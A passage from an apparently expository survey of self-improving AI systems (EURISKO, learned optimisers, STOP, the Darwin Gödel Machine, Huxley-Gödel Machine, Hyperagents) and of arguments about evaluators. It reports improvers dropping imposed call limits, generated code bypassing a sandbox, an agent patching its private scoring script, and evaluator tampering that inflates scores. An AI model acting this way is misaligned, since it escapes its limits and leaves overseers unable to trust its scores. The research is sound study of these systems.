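A third explanation is that EURISKO relied on knowledge that Lenat had put in and used it up. This fits his turn to Cyc and his observation that the program did best in fields people had barely explored. The three explanations are compatible, and nobody has run the experiments that could separate them. *let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 post on the LessWrong forum, reported no known confirmation of Lenat's results and no known serious attempt at one. Lenat kept the source code private during his lifetime. People found it in public archives in 2023 and had EURISKO running again a year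 later, so such experiments may now be possible.

### Optimisers that train optimisers

When a neural network learns, an optimiser adjusts its weights after each batch of examples. People design most optimisers by hand, including Adam, a popular one. A learned optimiser is a neural network that does this job. Its own weights need training too, which gives two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimiser trains a small network on some task. In the outer loop, another optimiser adjusts the learned optimiser so that it does better next time. This outer optimiser, usually Adam, is the improver.

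*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned optimiser trained on about 6,000 tasks. Its average loss on unseen tasks was 0.113 (lower is better), compared with 0.262 for Adam with one setting for all tasks and 0.152 for Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. A hand-designed optimiser tuned with 1,000 trials on each task did better than the learned one, with a loss of 0.043.

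Metz and colleagues then replaced Adam with the learned optimiser in the outer loop and used it to train new learned optimisers from scratch. They likened this to the first time a compiler can compile itself. The learned optimiser did about as well as Adam for 10,000 updates, although training an optimiser was unlike any task it had been trained on. After that its performance worsened, which they suspected was because it had been trained only on inner runs of 10,000 steps. It also made no progress without a limit on the size of the gradients, which they had carried over from the setup for Adam.

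This was close to a fork comparison between a learned improver and a hand-designed one, and neither did better. The loop also ran only once, because the optimiser doing the training stayed fixed while it trained the others.

### Ten optimisers from a random start

A few months later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues trained learned optimisers without using Adam (*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, 2021). They started with a population of ten learned optimisers with random weights and used its members to train one another.

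A random optimiser trains networks poorly, so the process needed a way to keep lucky improvements. The researchers adapted population based training, in which many networks learn side by side. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes how a network that is doing badly can copy the weights and settings of a better one and then randomly change the settings. About every three hours in the 2021 run, the researchers scored two random members of the population on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimiser that was training it. Half the time, they then assigned it a new trainer chosen at random from the population.

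The selection rule chose trainers only by how well the optimisers they were training performed. Because the tasks varied widely, Metz and colleagues expected an optimiser that did well on them to be good at training optimisers too.

At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged (their results got worse without limit). After some days they did as well as Adam did with a single learning rate for all tasks. Outer training then sped up, and the optimisers eventually beat Adam even when Adam's learning rate was tuned for each problem. Metz and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop in which better optimisers train themselves faster.

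Progress per day did rise, and the explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. Learning curves often start slowly and then steepen under a fixed optimiser, and no run used Adam to train the same ten networks on the same budget. No one reported a fork comparison between an early and a late member of the population either. The final win over Adam was also on the kinds of tasks used in training, so it is not a held-out test.

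The paper does not report a plateau. The run ended after ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores. If it used the whole cluster, it took about 13,700 core-years, compared with roughly 5,000 for training the 2020 optimiser. The method may have saved researchers' time, as its developers hoped, but there is no sign that it reduced the amount of computing needed.

There is some reason to think such a run would eventually slow down. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that population based training is greedy. It favours whatever is ahead when the comparison is made, which can lead to poor performance later. Good hand-made schedules, for example, often keep the learning rate high for much of training, even though lowering it early would give quicker gains. Similarly, a trainer that does well over three hours could displace one that would do better over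 three weeks. It is unknown whether this happened in the 2021 run.

Later work on learned optimisers emphasised scale. *VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up* (2022) cites both self-training papers.

### What went back and what stayed fixed

| Case | What went back into the improver | What stayed fixed | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | A faster build | The source code, including the optimising method | The next build is identical |
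| EURISKO | New heuristics and slots | The protected code and, in practice, the control code | Disputed: its language, unusable concepts or a lack of knowledge |
| Learned optimiser, 2020 | One trained optimiser | The network's design, the tasks and the limit on gradients | Performance worsened after 10,000 updates |
| Learned optimisers, 2021 | The current population, again and again | The network's design, the tasks and the selection method | The run ended after ten days |

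Of these systems, only the compiler had to stop improving, and its limit follows from a short proof. The others ran into practical difficulties or ran out of time, and might have gone further with a different design.

The cases also suggest that letting a system change more of itself does not by itself bring larger gains. EURISKO could alter almost anything in itself, but its edits worked mainly where Lenat had divided the code into small pieces with a known purpose. They failed in the control code, where a change could break everything else. The optimisers of 2021 were the most restricted of the three cases, since they could change only the weights of a network with a fixed design, yet they produced the clearest acceleration. Their changes were small, the researchers could score the results on a hundred tasks, and a better optimiser in the population could usually replace one that had changed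 for the worse.

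## Systems that can edit their own improver

Lenat had to divide EURISKO's heuristics into small labelled parts before the program could edit them successfully. Language models can make sensible changes to a whole page of ordinary code, so an improver can now edit itself without this preparation. Four systems built since 2023 take advantage of this. They differ in how much of the improver they can rewrite, but none changes the weights of its base model.

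### STOP: an improver that receives its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple program that improves other programs. This seed improver, I, takes a program s, a utility function u that scores such programs, and a language model L. It prompts the model for several better versions of s, scores each with u and returns the best, s′ = I(u, s, L).

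The improver is also a program, so it can take its own code as s. For this it needs a utility function that scores improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give an improver n tasks, each with a starting program, and average the scores of the n programs it returns. They call this average the meta-utility, û:

û(I) = [u₁(I(u₁, s₁, L)) + … + uₙ(I(uₙ, sₙ, L))] / n

A run then goes as follows.

1. The seed improver I₀ receives its own code as the program to improve and û as the utility function.
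2. It asks the model for new versions of that code and tries each version on the tasks.
3. The version with the highest meta-utility becomes I₁.
4. I₁ receives its own code and looks for I₂, using whatever search method it now contains.

In the main experiment, a program had to work out a hidden rule from examples and then use it to label new strings. Each example was a string of ten bits with a label showing whether an odd number of the bits in certain unknown positions were 1. Some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on fresh instances of the task rose over the first three rounds.

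GPT-4 proposed various search methods, most often beam search, which keeps the few best versions and extends each. One improver from the tenth round kept its three best solutions and divided its attempts between new ideas and refinements, depending on which had worked better so far.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one improver that had done well after four rounds and gave it five new tasks. Starting from the same programs as the seed improver, it did better on all five. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the seed improver's programs scored 21.2 per cent and the new improver's scored 75.1. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the scores were 20.6 and 22.1.

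This is evidence of improver gain, but it comes from a single improver and covers only ordinary programs. STOP requires each improver to be good at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can be better at the tasks without being better at improving improvers.

### Where STOP went backwards

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell over successive rounds. Only 12 per cent of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 per cent or more. GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at rewriting the improver, even though the seed improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 per cent) than with GPT-4 (61 per cent). GPT-4's initial score was lower mainly because it wrote more complex solutions that ran out of time.

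Some of the methods GPT-3.5 proposed worked on short programs but damaged long ones. One replaced text in randomly chosen lines, with a low probability for each line. A short task program often still worked after this, but the improver's own code did not.

In another failure, the loop halted because an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged got the highest score. This could happen when most of the proposed improvers made the task programs worse. Such an improver returns its own code when asked to improve itself, so every later round does the same. In STOP, the current improver also chooses its successor, so no outside rule could reject it.

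Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself stays the same. This reason holds only if the weights must be part of the self. Sunehag's criterion doesn't require that, but it does require the successor to be better at producing the next improvement. STOP's experiments don't include a fork comparison to test this.

STOP also had trouble enforcing its limits on model calls, which were at first instructions in the seed improver's code. New versions often dropped these instructions for "simplification", and the improver selected versions that ignored the limits because they performed better. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the utility function and the model interface. They also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 revisions of an improver that ran code in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted programs. The code appeared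 to bypass the sandbox in 0.42 per cent of the revisions, and a written warning did not lower the rate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad revision can spoil the rest of the run. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that avoids this by keeping an archive of every working version of its coding agent. The agent solves programming tasks and also edits its own code, so it is also the improver. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The DGM relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.

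The first agent is the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays files and overwrites them whole. Each iteration has five steps.

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, and describes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
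4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The search favours parents that score well and have few working children. An agent with a score α between 0 and 1 and n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose one agent scores 0.5 and has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another agent scores only 0.3 but has no children, so its weight is 0.12 and the search is slightly more likely to pick it.

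Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in real Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gained an editing tool that could replace a few lines instead of a whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

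The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although Polyglot was not used to select it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. The changes found on Polyglot depended more on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they raised the score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

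### The run with a frozen improver

These results show that the product improved. To test whether it mattered that modified agents made later edits, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made every edit, so the agents in the archive could change but never took over the editing. Two other versions changed the search. One always edited the highest-scoring agent, and the other kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive.

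| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version with the frozen improver gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with the full version's 30, and 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. So about three-fifths of the improvement did not depend on improved agents doing the editing. The rest may have, but the comparison isn't clean enough to be sure.

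Unequal costs complicate the comparison. Both versions ran for 80 iterations, but a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and a frozen run about $10,000. The better agents tended to use more model calls. Zhang and colleagues report that the frozen version's gains tapered off early, so spending another $12,000 on it might have helped little, but they did not test this.

The results may also be partly due to chance. The gap on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full version on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, which suggests it is fairly stable. However, there is only one figure for the frozen version.

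The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence about the improver, because it measures the edits themselves. It was 51.3 per cent in the full run on SWE-bench and 32.5 per cent in the frozen run. But the two improvers were editing different agents, and the later agents' code might have been easier to change safely.

The returned improver also did only part of the job, because in both versions o1 decided what to change and the agent carried out the instructions. If later agents were better improvers, it was because they were better at making changes that o1 had planned.

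### When good agents have poor descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks is also better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. Their own results gave some reason to doubt this, because the ancestors of their best agent on SWE-bench included two that scored lower than their parents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption on completed family trees of agents. They compared each agent's score with the highest score among its descendants. In the DGM's trees, the correlation between the two was 0.285 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. In the trees of SICA, another self-editing coding agent, which always edits the best version so far, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.274, respectively.

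These correlations are weak partly because of how the comparison works. Every other agent in a tree descends from the first one, so the first agent always has the best descendants, even though it is usually among the lowest scorers. More generally, an agent's descendants include all of its children's descendants, so its best descendant is at least as good as theirs. In any tree that improves over time, this lowers the correlation whether or not good coders make good improvers.

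A high-scoring descendant also doesn't show that its ancestor was a good improver, since the ancestor's code may have had flaws that were easy to fix. This distinction matters less for the search, because either kind of agent is worth developing. Wang and colleagues therefore built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses agents to edit based on the record of each agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). HGM estimates a clade's promise as the number of tests its members have passed divided by the number they have taken.

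Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, while its two children pass 8 and 7 of 20. Its clade has passed 27 of 60, or 45 per cent. Agent B passes 9 of 20, but its children pass 12 and 13, so its clade has passed 34 of 60, or 57 per cent. A search guided by each agent's own score would favour A, but HGM favours B.

HGM chooses which agent to edit by drawing a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, then taking the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests, so a new clade is sometimes chosen even when its success rate is not the highest. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the search concentrates on the best clades.

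HGM also assigns tests one at a time, each to the agent that looks most promising based on its own test results, whereas the DGM gives each new agent a batch of tests at once. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

### What the clade measure bought

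Wang and colleagues gave HGM, the DGM and SICA the same first agent and up to 800 tests each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the first agent scored 40 per cent, HGM's best agent scored 56.7, the DGM's 53.3 and SICA's 50. HGM's lead over the DGM was two tasks. SICA's result is also hard to compare, because it ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, HGM scored 30.5 per cent, the DGM 27.1 and SICA 25.4.

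The difference in computing time was larger. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the DGM, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. But HGM also runs edits and tests in parallel without waiting for each batch to finish, so the difference isn't due entirely to the clade measure.

A longer run gives better evidence that the agents improved. The score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent after 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified with the small model GPT-5 mini. On tasks from a related benchmark that were not used for selection, the first agent scored 34.8 per cent and the new one 40.1. SWE-agent, a widely used agent designed by people, scored 39.6 with the same model.

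The clade measure also correlated more strongly with the quality of later descendants. Its correlations were 0.778 and 0.626, even after Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate. However, an agent's own score is based on less information, because it includes nothing about descendants. Each correlation was also calculated from the trees grown by the method being tested, so the three methods were not predicting the same outcomes.

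Wang and colleagues prove that a search using the true value of each clade, instead of an estimate, could imitate the Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. It supports the choice of target, but gives little evidence of how well the estimate works with a few dozen tests per clade.

HGM's agents have no more control over the search than the DGM's. People replaced the DGM's selection rule with a new one, and the agents could not change either rule.

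### Hyperagents

The DGM's approach also depends on the task being programming. An agent that writes poems could get better at poetry without getting better at editing its own code. Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the DGM, also led *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project to remove this limit. It puts two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the task, and a meta agent, which is the improver, edits the program. Because the program includes the meta agent's own code, the meta agent can rewrite itself.

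A hyperagent can also change how it plans its edits. In the DGM, o1 followed a fixed prompt to diagnose an agent's failures, and Zhang and colleagues say that systems derived from the DGM share such hand-written limits. A hyperagent has no separate planner. Its first meta agent receives the location of the code, the past results, the number of iterations left and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. Its first task agent makes a single call to a language model and returns the response.

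The rest of the loop resembles the DGM's. The search picks a parent from an archive, the parent produces an edited version of itself, and the new version attempts the tasks and joins the archive if it works. The selection rule again favors parents with high scores and few working children, but it compares each score with the average of the three best scores so far instead of a fixed value of 0.5.

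On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly as large a gain as the DGM had made. The more important tests were outside programming. In one, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and the held-out task was to write rewards for making the robot raise its body as high as possible.

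Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times and report medians. After 100 iterations, the hyperagents' score on held-out papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, and their robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The scores were 0.0 and 0.213 with the meta agent frozen at its first version, and 0.0 and 0.116 with no archive. The hyperagents' lead over both of these versions was statistically significant.

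However, the first agent scored 0.0, far below what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, because its answers were not in the required format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute part of the early gain to learning the interface. That part may be large. One hyperagent's notes describe a version that accepted 94 per cent of papers and was still right 52 per cent of the time, so an agent could get most of the way to 0.710 by answering in the right format with hardly any judgement.

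A fairer comparison was with a version of the DGM whose planning prompt had been rewritten by hand for the new tasks. It scored 0.590 on papers and 0.348 on robots, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. So the hyperagents did about as well as a system that people had adapted to the tasks, without needing manual adaptation themselves.

### A transferred improver and mathematics grading

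Zhang and colleagues define imp@k (improvement at k) to measure an improver separately from the agents it works on. A meta agent, which stays fixed, starts from a given task agent and produces up to k new ones, building on its own earlier results. imp@k is the test score of the new task agent that does best on a validation set, minus the starting agent's test score.

They moved hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. The table gives the median imp@50 over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

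| Meta agent | Starting task agent | imp@50 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Transferred | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows amount to a fork comparison. The transferred meta agent produced far better graders and accounted for almost all of the benefit, since the transferred task agent alone added little. A similar test with agents from the hand-adapted DGM gave an imp@50 of 0.0.

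This is stronger evidence of improver gain than the DGM's frozen run, because both improvers began with the same agent. (An iteration may not cost the same with both meta agents, so the budgets match in number of attempts and perhaps not in money.)

Here too, though, the original task agent scores 0.0 at grading because it doesn't give its answers in the required format. In most runs, the original meta agent failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The transferred meta agent fixed it and could then improve the task agent's accuracy. The wide interval in the second row, from 0.0 to 0.560, also suggests an obstacle that some runs get past and others don't.

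Getting past such an obstacle is a skill for an improver, but the gap of 0.62 doesn't measure how much better the new improver is at the harder work that follows. To measure that, both meta agents would have to start from a grader that already gives answers in the right format.

One run does start from such a grader, ProofAutoGrader, which people designed for this benchmark. Its score on the test set rose from 0.670 to 0.700 after 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, while the average size of the errors barely changed. The original meta agent was not given the same starting point, so these figures show that the grader improved, but not which meta agent would have improved it more.

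The hyperagents' code suggests why the transferred meta agents did better. One had written a performance tracker, which recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were improving. Another addition was a memory that later versions could read. One entry contained a plan to combine version 55, which was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, with version 64, which was more balanced. A later entry recorded that a change had gone too far and made the reviewer accept almost everything. Neither a performance tracker nor a memory is specific to reviewing papers, so both could plausibly help with mathematics too.

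### Whether the gains accumulated

The meta agent stayed fixed in the imp@50 tests. Zhang and colleagues also let transferred and original hyperagents keep editing themselves for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. If improvements to the improver compound, hyperagents that start with a better improver should pull ahead.

The transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), and the original ones reached 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents progressed faster early on because they had a better improver, but the original ones had almost caught up by the end.

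Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that gains could accumulate across runs. They point out that progress gets harder at higher scores, which could hide an advantage. With five runs on each side, a modest advantage could also easily go undetected. But the result is equally consistent with a one-time speedup from a set of useful tools that any hyperagent eventually finds. Zhang and colleagues say that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

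### What people still write by hand

The four systems are more alike in what they can edit than their names suggest. STOP, the oldest, is the only one in which the improver's own code selected between versions in the main experiments.

| Can the system change this? | STOP | DGM | HGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code that makes edits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The step that decides what to edit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
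| The choice of which version to edit next | Yes | No | No | Only in a preliminary trial |
| The tasks and their scoring | No | No | No | No |
| The base model | No | No | No | No |

One criticism of these systems is that they improve themselves inside a process that people designed and the systems cannot alter. Zhang and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work. If a fixed improver limits an agent, they argue, adding a second improver to improve the first only moves the limit up a level, and each further improver would do the same. Their solution is the hyperagent, a program that edits itself. But the hyperagent still runs inside a fixed, hand-written search process, which they list as a limitation.

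In the DGM's results, the parts of the process that people wrote contributed at least as much to the final SWE-bench score as the system's edits to its own improver did. Freezing the improver lowered the score by 11 points. Replacing the hand-written rule for choosing parents with a simpler one that always took the best agent lowered it by 10.3 points, and removing the archive lowered it by 27.

A fixed level does not rule out recursive gain, because an improver could keep getting better at planning and making edits while the search around it stays the same. But the search determines which improvers run and how often. If it selects the wrong ones, as Wang and colleagues argue the DGM's search does, a better improver may go unused in the archive.

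In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents fixed to isolate the effect of self-editing. In a separate preliminary trial, they let hyperagents modify that rule too. They report that the hyperagents began to rediscover and adapt known search strategies, but leave open whether such systems can reliably find rules that beat carefully hand-written ones.

They keep the outer process fixed for experimental stability and safety, and suggest that later versions could also let hyperagents change how the evaluation works. That would be a larger step than letting them choose parents, because every score reported for these systems depends on an evaluation that the systems could not edit.

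## The argument that a system cannot rewrite the part that judges it

In STOP, the DGM, HGM and Hyperagents, the system could not change the tasks or how they were scored. Some writers see this as a general limit on self-improvement: a system cannot rewrite the part that judges it. The argument has no standard version, but it can be stated in four steps.

1. Any loop that keeps some changes and drops others needs a judge, meaning an evaluator that scores the changes and a selection rule that acts on the scores.
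2. The judge lies outside the set of parts that the loop can change.
3. A loop can improve only as far as its judge can tell better from worse.
4. So improvement never reaches the whole system, and the judge sets its limit.

Chen, Wang and Qu state step 3 most strongly, writing in their survey that a loop's ceiling is "exactly the quality" of the signal that replaces human judgement. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group based mainly at Cambridge, write in a blog post that a self-improving agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. Philipp Schmid relies on step 2 in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He writes that today's agents can edit their prompts, tools and code but can't redefine success, and concludes that their self-improvement isn't recursive.

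None of these writers thinks the limit is permanent, and all of them describe or call for evaluators that improve too.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. A loop that kept every change would need no judge, but it would depend entirely on its proposals being good on average. The argument first runs into problems at step 2.

### What "outside" can mean

Step 2 could describe how people build these systems, claim that they couldn't build them otherwise, or warn them not to.

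The argument is mostly right as a description of existing systems. Of the 90 papers in the audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 14 describe a system that changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Other systems can rewrite only part of the judge. In AIDE², the outer loop can rewrite how an agent picks the solution it hands in, but not how the loop picks between agents. Being able to rewrite part of a judge doesn't guarantee a better one. One rewrite added a safeguard against lucky high scores, which marked a solution down for being far from the median of the top few. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the safeguard on later runs, they found that it had never changed a choice.

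The separation between a system and the part that judges it can also fail. The final AIDE² agent patched the private scoring script, which crashed whenever a single test case failed. The agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode".

Suppose a solution passes 19 of 20 cases. The broken script would give it no valid score at all, while the patched one can give it credit for the 19. The patched score is more accurate, and Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw when it might have exploited it. But the selection rule compared only grades. It would have accepted a patch that counted the failed case as a pass just as readily, provided the grade went up. The repair also means that the loop didn't measure all its agents in quite the same way, so the patch itself may account for some of the final rise in the grade. (The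 four fresh benchmarks lay outside the run, so this doubt doesn't extend to them.)

Step 2 is false as a claim about what is possible, because a program with permission to write to a scoring script can change it. EURISKO could alter nearly all of its own code, which is how one heuristic got credit for other heuristics' discoveries. In STOP, each improver selected its own successor.

A more careful version holds that something has to decide on each change, and that it can't be the thing under review. Even if so, it doesn't follow that any one part must stay the same for ever. On a ship, somebody has to be awake at every hour of the night, but no sailor has to stay awake all night. Two evaluators could take turns in the same way, each deciding whether to replace the other. (Whether a system can prove that its replacement deserves trust is a separate question, and one for logic.)

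Step 2 makes good sense as a warning. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and then deletes 30 of those it got wrong. Its score rises from 60 to 86 per cent, although it has learned nothing. As Schmid puts it, once an agent can edit the evaluator, the score stops being evidence. The same thing can happen without deliberate cheating. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy did not change. They also warn of "criterion drift", in which the judge changes between rounds. The scores are then no longer on one scale, and rising scores may show only that the judge has become more lenient.

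The warning justifies keeping some measure out of the system's reach, but that measure doesn't have to be the one that guides each step of the search. Several recent systems can change the measure that guides their search while a separate one stays fixed.

### Fixed tests with and without a top mark

Step 3 is plainly true of a test on which an agent can get a perfect score. If two agents each answer all 50 questions correctly, their scores can't show which is better, and a loop that relies on those scores has no basis for choosing between them. Iacob and colleagues compare such an agent to a student who studies for one exam, aces it and stops.

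Other fixed measures have no maximum score. A clock can show that a program's running time has fallen from 2.5 seconds to 2.4, and it will still work if the program becomes ten times faster. Schmid describes autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the change if prediction error on separate text falls. In about 700 experiments, the loop found about 20 changes that carried over, and they cut the time needed to match an older model, GPT-2, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. AlphaEvolve, another of Schmid's examples, evolves programs using scores from an automatic evaluator. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method it was compared with.

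Measures like these have a limit, since no program runs in zero time. But that limit comes from the task, so improving the judge wouldn't change it.

A contest against earlier versions gets harder even though the rule for winning stays the same. In Go, for example, each new version has to beat a stronger opponent than the last one did. But beating the latest version does not always mean progress. In rock, paper, scissors, always choosing paper beats always choosing rock, then scissors beats paper, and then rock beats scissors, so three wins in a row lead back to the first strategy. Testing each version against all the earlier ones would expose such a cycle.

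Step 3 is right only in that the measure does not cover everything. Timing code, for example, does not measure whether anyone can read it. Even this limit is not strict, because a change selected for one purpose can help with another. Some of the AIDE² agents' largest gains came in weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks used for selection. On another separate set of tasks, the later agents also exploited weak tests less often than the first agent did, although the grade had never measured this. Both side effects happened to be good, but nothing in the loop would have prevented bad ones.

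### Fields with a cheap judge and fields without

Most builders of self-improving systems avoid difficult judging by choosing tasks that a machine can mark. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduces MetaRSI, surveys 45 recent systems. In 69 per cent of them, the loop relies on a target that a machine can check: a set of software tests, an answer key, a number to raise or lower, or a multiple-choice label. Of the other 14, ten operate in games where the agent controls a character.

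A second count in the same paper covers 55 self-improvement loops and 22 fields of work. The paper places each field on one of five rungs based on how people check practical work in that field.

| Rung | How people check the work | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Tests and exact answers; simulation; reproducing a published result | 53 |
| 4 | Carrying out a procedure with an instrument | 1, in robotics |
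| 5 | Experts' marks, with no known right answer | 1, in law |

The number of loops grew from 22 to 55 in August 2026, and all 33 new ones were on the two lowest rungs. Eight of the fields have never had a loop.

Gaps in models' knowledge do not seem to fully explain why fields on higher rungs have fewer loops. Tan and colleagues tested this on the 17 fields for which they had a measure of the models' knowledge. With knowledge held constant, the correlation between a field's rung and its number of loops was −0.67. The correlation between knowledge and loops, with rung held constant, was 0.45, which could be chance in so small a sample. Economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy are all on the top rung, yet models know about as much about them as about some fields where loops are common.

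Seventeen fields are too few to settle which factor matters more. A count of published loops also shows only what researchers have found easy to build, which may be much less than is possible. Tan and colleagues argue that self-improvement should move into open-ended fields, but they tested MetaRSI on code and on science questions with fixed answers. They also isolated its evaluator from every part of the system that makes changes.

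The census suggests that step 3 matters most in the fields on the top rung. Those fields are difficult because nobody has a cheap and reliable judge for them, not because the judge is fixed.

### Whether recursion needs an editable judge

Schmid defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which a system makes lasting changes that improve both its performance and its ability to improve further. This definition doesn't mention a judge, but he then adds the condition that later rounds must face a harder test that the system still can't cheat. Hyperagents only comes close to meeting that standard, because its scoring stayed outside the editable code.

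The added condition excludes clear cases of recursion. Suppose an improver produces a successor that needs half the work to achieve the next comparable speed-up of a sorting program, and that successor produces another that halves the work again. The same stopwatch and the same method of counting work could measure every round. Sunehag's criterion requires the evaluator to stay the same, since otherwise nobody could compare the rounds. Recursion requires the new improver to do its job better than the old one did, which can happen under a fixed judge.

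Step 4 can therefore be true without mattering much. A system that cannot change the part that judges it can still improve everything that produces its performance. The same holds for other fixed parts, such as the rule for choosing parents, which hyperagents could edit only in a preliminary trial.

Schmid's argument is stronger when the fixed test can no longer measure further improvement, or when no existing test measures the goal well. In either case, a loop can't continue for long unless somebody or something provides a better judge.

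Cost is another reason to want an evaluator that can improve. Srikanth and colleagues report that testing a rewritten agent costs far more than proposing the rewrite, and Iacob and colleagues find that evaluation accounts for almost all the cost of their searches. Even if the tests never became harder, an equally accurate evaluator at half the price would let an improver try nearly twice as many changes for the same money.

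### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the Cambridge group in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The name refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep evolving because the species around them do. The system uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method. Each version in its archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge such work, and a meta agent that edits all of this code, including its own. Evaluators can change only at set points called checkpoints, and the period between two checkpoints is called an epoch.

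1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, for example a program that reviews scientific papers.
2. During the epoch, the search produces new writers and new reviewers. The frozen reviewer scores the writers. The new reviewers take a separate test, the anchor, which is a fixed set of papers with known decisions to accept or reject.
3. At the checkpoint, the system compares the old reviewer with the new ones on the anchor. The best one becomes the frozen reviewer for the next epoch, and the old one stays if there is a tie.
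4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It scores stored papers again only when the search needs them.

Step 3 compares evaluators using a cautiously low estimate of their true accuracy. For an evaluator with S right answers and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). Suppose a new reviewer has got 9 of 10 papers right and the old one 80 of 100. The new reviewer has the better record, but its low estimate is about 64 per cent and the old one's is about 73, so the system keeps the old one until there is more evidence.

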